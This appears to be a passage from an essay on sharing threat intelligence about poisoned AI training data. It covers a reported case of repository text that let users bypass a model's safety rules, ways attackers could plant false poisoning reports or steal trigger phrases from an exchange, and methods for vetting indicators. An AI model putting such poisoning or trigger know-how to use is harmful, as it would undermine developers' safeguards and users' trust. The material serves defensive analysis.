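A threat-sharing body with few incidents to discuss may struggle to keep its members interested. Banerjee and Aarne cite one real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They say the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't easily check how much the text contributed.

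If that account is right, the case also supports sharing, because other developers collect code from the same public sites and could have searched for those repositories. But DeepSeek is not among the companies Banerjee and Aarne propose as members.

Warnings are also less useful when developers have different data. Two companies that train on their own users' conversations may have no poisoned examples in common. Web text overlaps more, since many developers use Common Crawl or crawl the same sites themselves. Sharing indicators would therefore probably help more with pretraining data than with private fine-tuning data.

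Secrecy may keep government warnings from the people who need them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a separate center for classified information about AI misuse, especially for biological and other weapons. Hersman expects that few company employees will have security clearances and that those who do will all be US citizens. If warnings about poisoning were classified too, many of the engineers who prepare training data couldn't read them.

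Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* reports that many agencies in existing sharing schemes can't move information between classified and unclassified systems. Hersman suggests preparing less sensitive versions of the information for wider distribution. This should work well against poisoning, because a developer can search for a domain or trigger phrase without knowing how an intelligence agency found it.

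More sharing can also mean more false alarms. Suppose each search rule wrongly matches one clean document in 100,000. In a collection of 100 million documents, one rule would flag about 1,000 clean documents, and 500 rules could flag as many as 500,000. An organisation that passed on everything it received could be less useful than one that sent out a few well-tested warnings a year.

### How an attacker could poison shared intelligence

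The 2020 ransomware case, one of the clearest known examples of poisoning, was an attack on shared intelligence. The misleading files reached security companies through a service for exchanging malware samples.

Security companies also use pooled samples to train malware detectors. If an attacker gets harmless files labelled as malicious, the detectors may block legitimate software. If the attacker gets malicious files labelled as harmless, the detectors may learn to let similar ones through. Other companies may then use these detectors to label new samples, which spreads the mistake and makes it look as if several sources agree.

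An exchange about poisoned training data would face similar risks. Someone could falsely report an honest website as poisoned, or a phrase common in writing about a particular subject, so that developers delete useful pages. A business might do this to a competitor, or a government might do it to keep information about an event out of models. The attacker wouldn't need access to anyone's training data. Attackers could also send many plausible but worthless reports, so that analysts have less time for the real ones.

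The errors Li and colleagues found suggest that it would be easy to plant false data in some feeds, although they did not investigate deliberate attacks. Twelve feeds contained addresses from reserved ranges that should never appear on the public internet, an error that a simple automatic check would have caught. Some services also collected reports from ordinary users, and combining many sources could make it impossible to tell where an indicator came from.

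Someone who broke into the exchange could learn trigger phrases that still work on unrepaired models, find out which poison the developers have discovered, or change the records. Gekker and colleagues recommend protecting the exchange as a high-value target.

### Checking a report before acting on it

An exchange can accept reports only from organisations whose identity it has verified. This prevents anonymous people from submitting false reports, but false reports can still come from stolen accounts or honest mistakes. Facebook's ThreatExchange was open only to members, yet one contributor's feed included more than 1,000 hashes of known software, about 0.1% of the feed. Strict membership rules could also exclude independent researchers with important findings.

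A member's good record doesn't guarantee that every indicator they share is reliable. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) argues that the quality of an individual indicator can matter more than the reputation of the member who sent it.

A second source can help if it is independent. If two sources each wrongly flag 5% of harmless sites, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same site only 0.25% of the time. If one copies the other, the figure is still 5%. Copying can be hard to rule out. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in one feed also appeared in a larger one, but couldn't tell whether either feed had copied the other.

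Requiring two sources would also exclude most genuine warnings if poisoning indicators overlap as little as the ones in those feeds. Giving each indicator a score is less drastic. *Discerning Reliable Cyber Threat Indicators for Timely Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes a model that combines several feeds and rates them partly on timeliness, completeness and how many known harmless items they list. For poisoning, the exchange could also repeat the sender's own test, for instance by asking for temporary access to the affected model and checking whether the trigger works.

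If an attacker has stolen a member's account, recipients can use digital signatures to find every report sent from it and check those reports again, though the signatures can't show that a report is true.

For training data, the dates in a shared rule should limit which pages it covers, not how long developers keep it. In ordinary feeds, an address may expire after 30 or 90 days because its next user may be innocent, while file hashes don't need to expire because the same file can't become harmless later. If a domain served poisoned pages from February to April, the rule should still cover those pages when a developer finds them in an old crawl years later, but it should not cover pages that a new owner publishes in June.

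Before using a rule to delete documents, a developer should test it on data that is almost certainly clean. A random sample of the developer's own web crawl may be good enough, because poison is so rare. If the rule matches nothing in a sample of n documents, the developer can be 95% confident that it matches no more than about 3/n of the whole collection. For a sample of one million, that is at most about 300 documents in a collection of 100 million.

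Losing every document on one subject might do more harm than losing 300 random documents, which would hardly matter. Suppose an attacker wants models to know nothing about a small charity and submits a rule that matches the only 100 pages about it. A sample of one million from the same collection would have about a 37% chance of containing none of those pages, so the rule could easily pass the test.

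The developer should therefore also look at what the rule would delete. One person can skim 100 pages in an afternoon. If there are too many to read, the developer can check whether most of them concern one subject, language or organisation. Setting the pages aside is also safer than erasing them, because the developer can then restore them before the next training run if the warning proves false.
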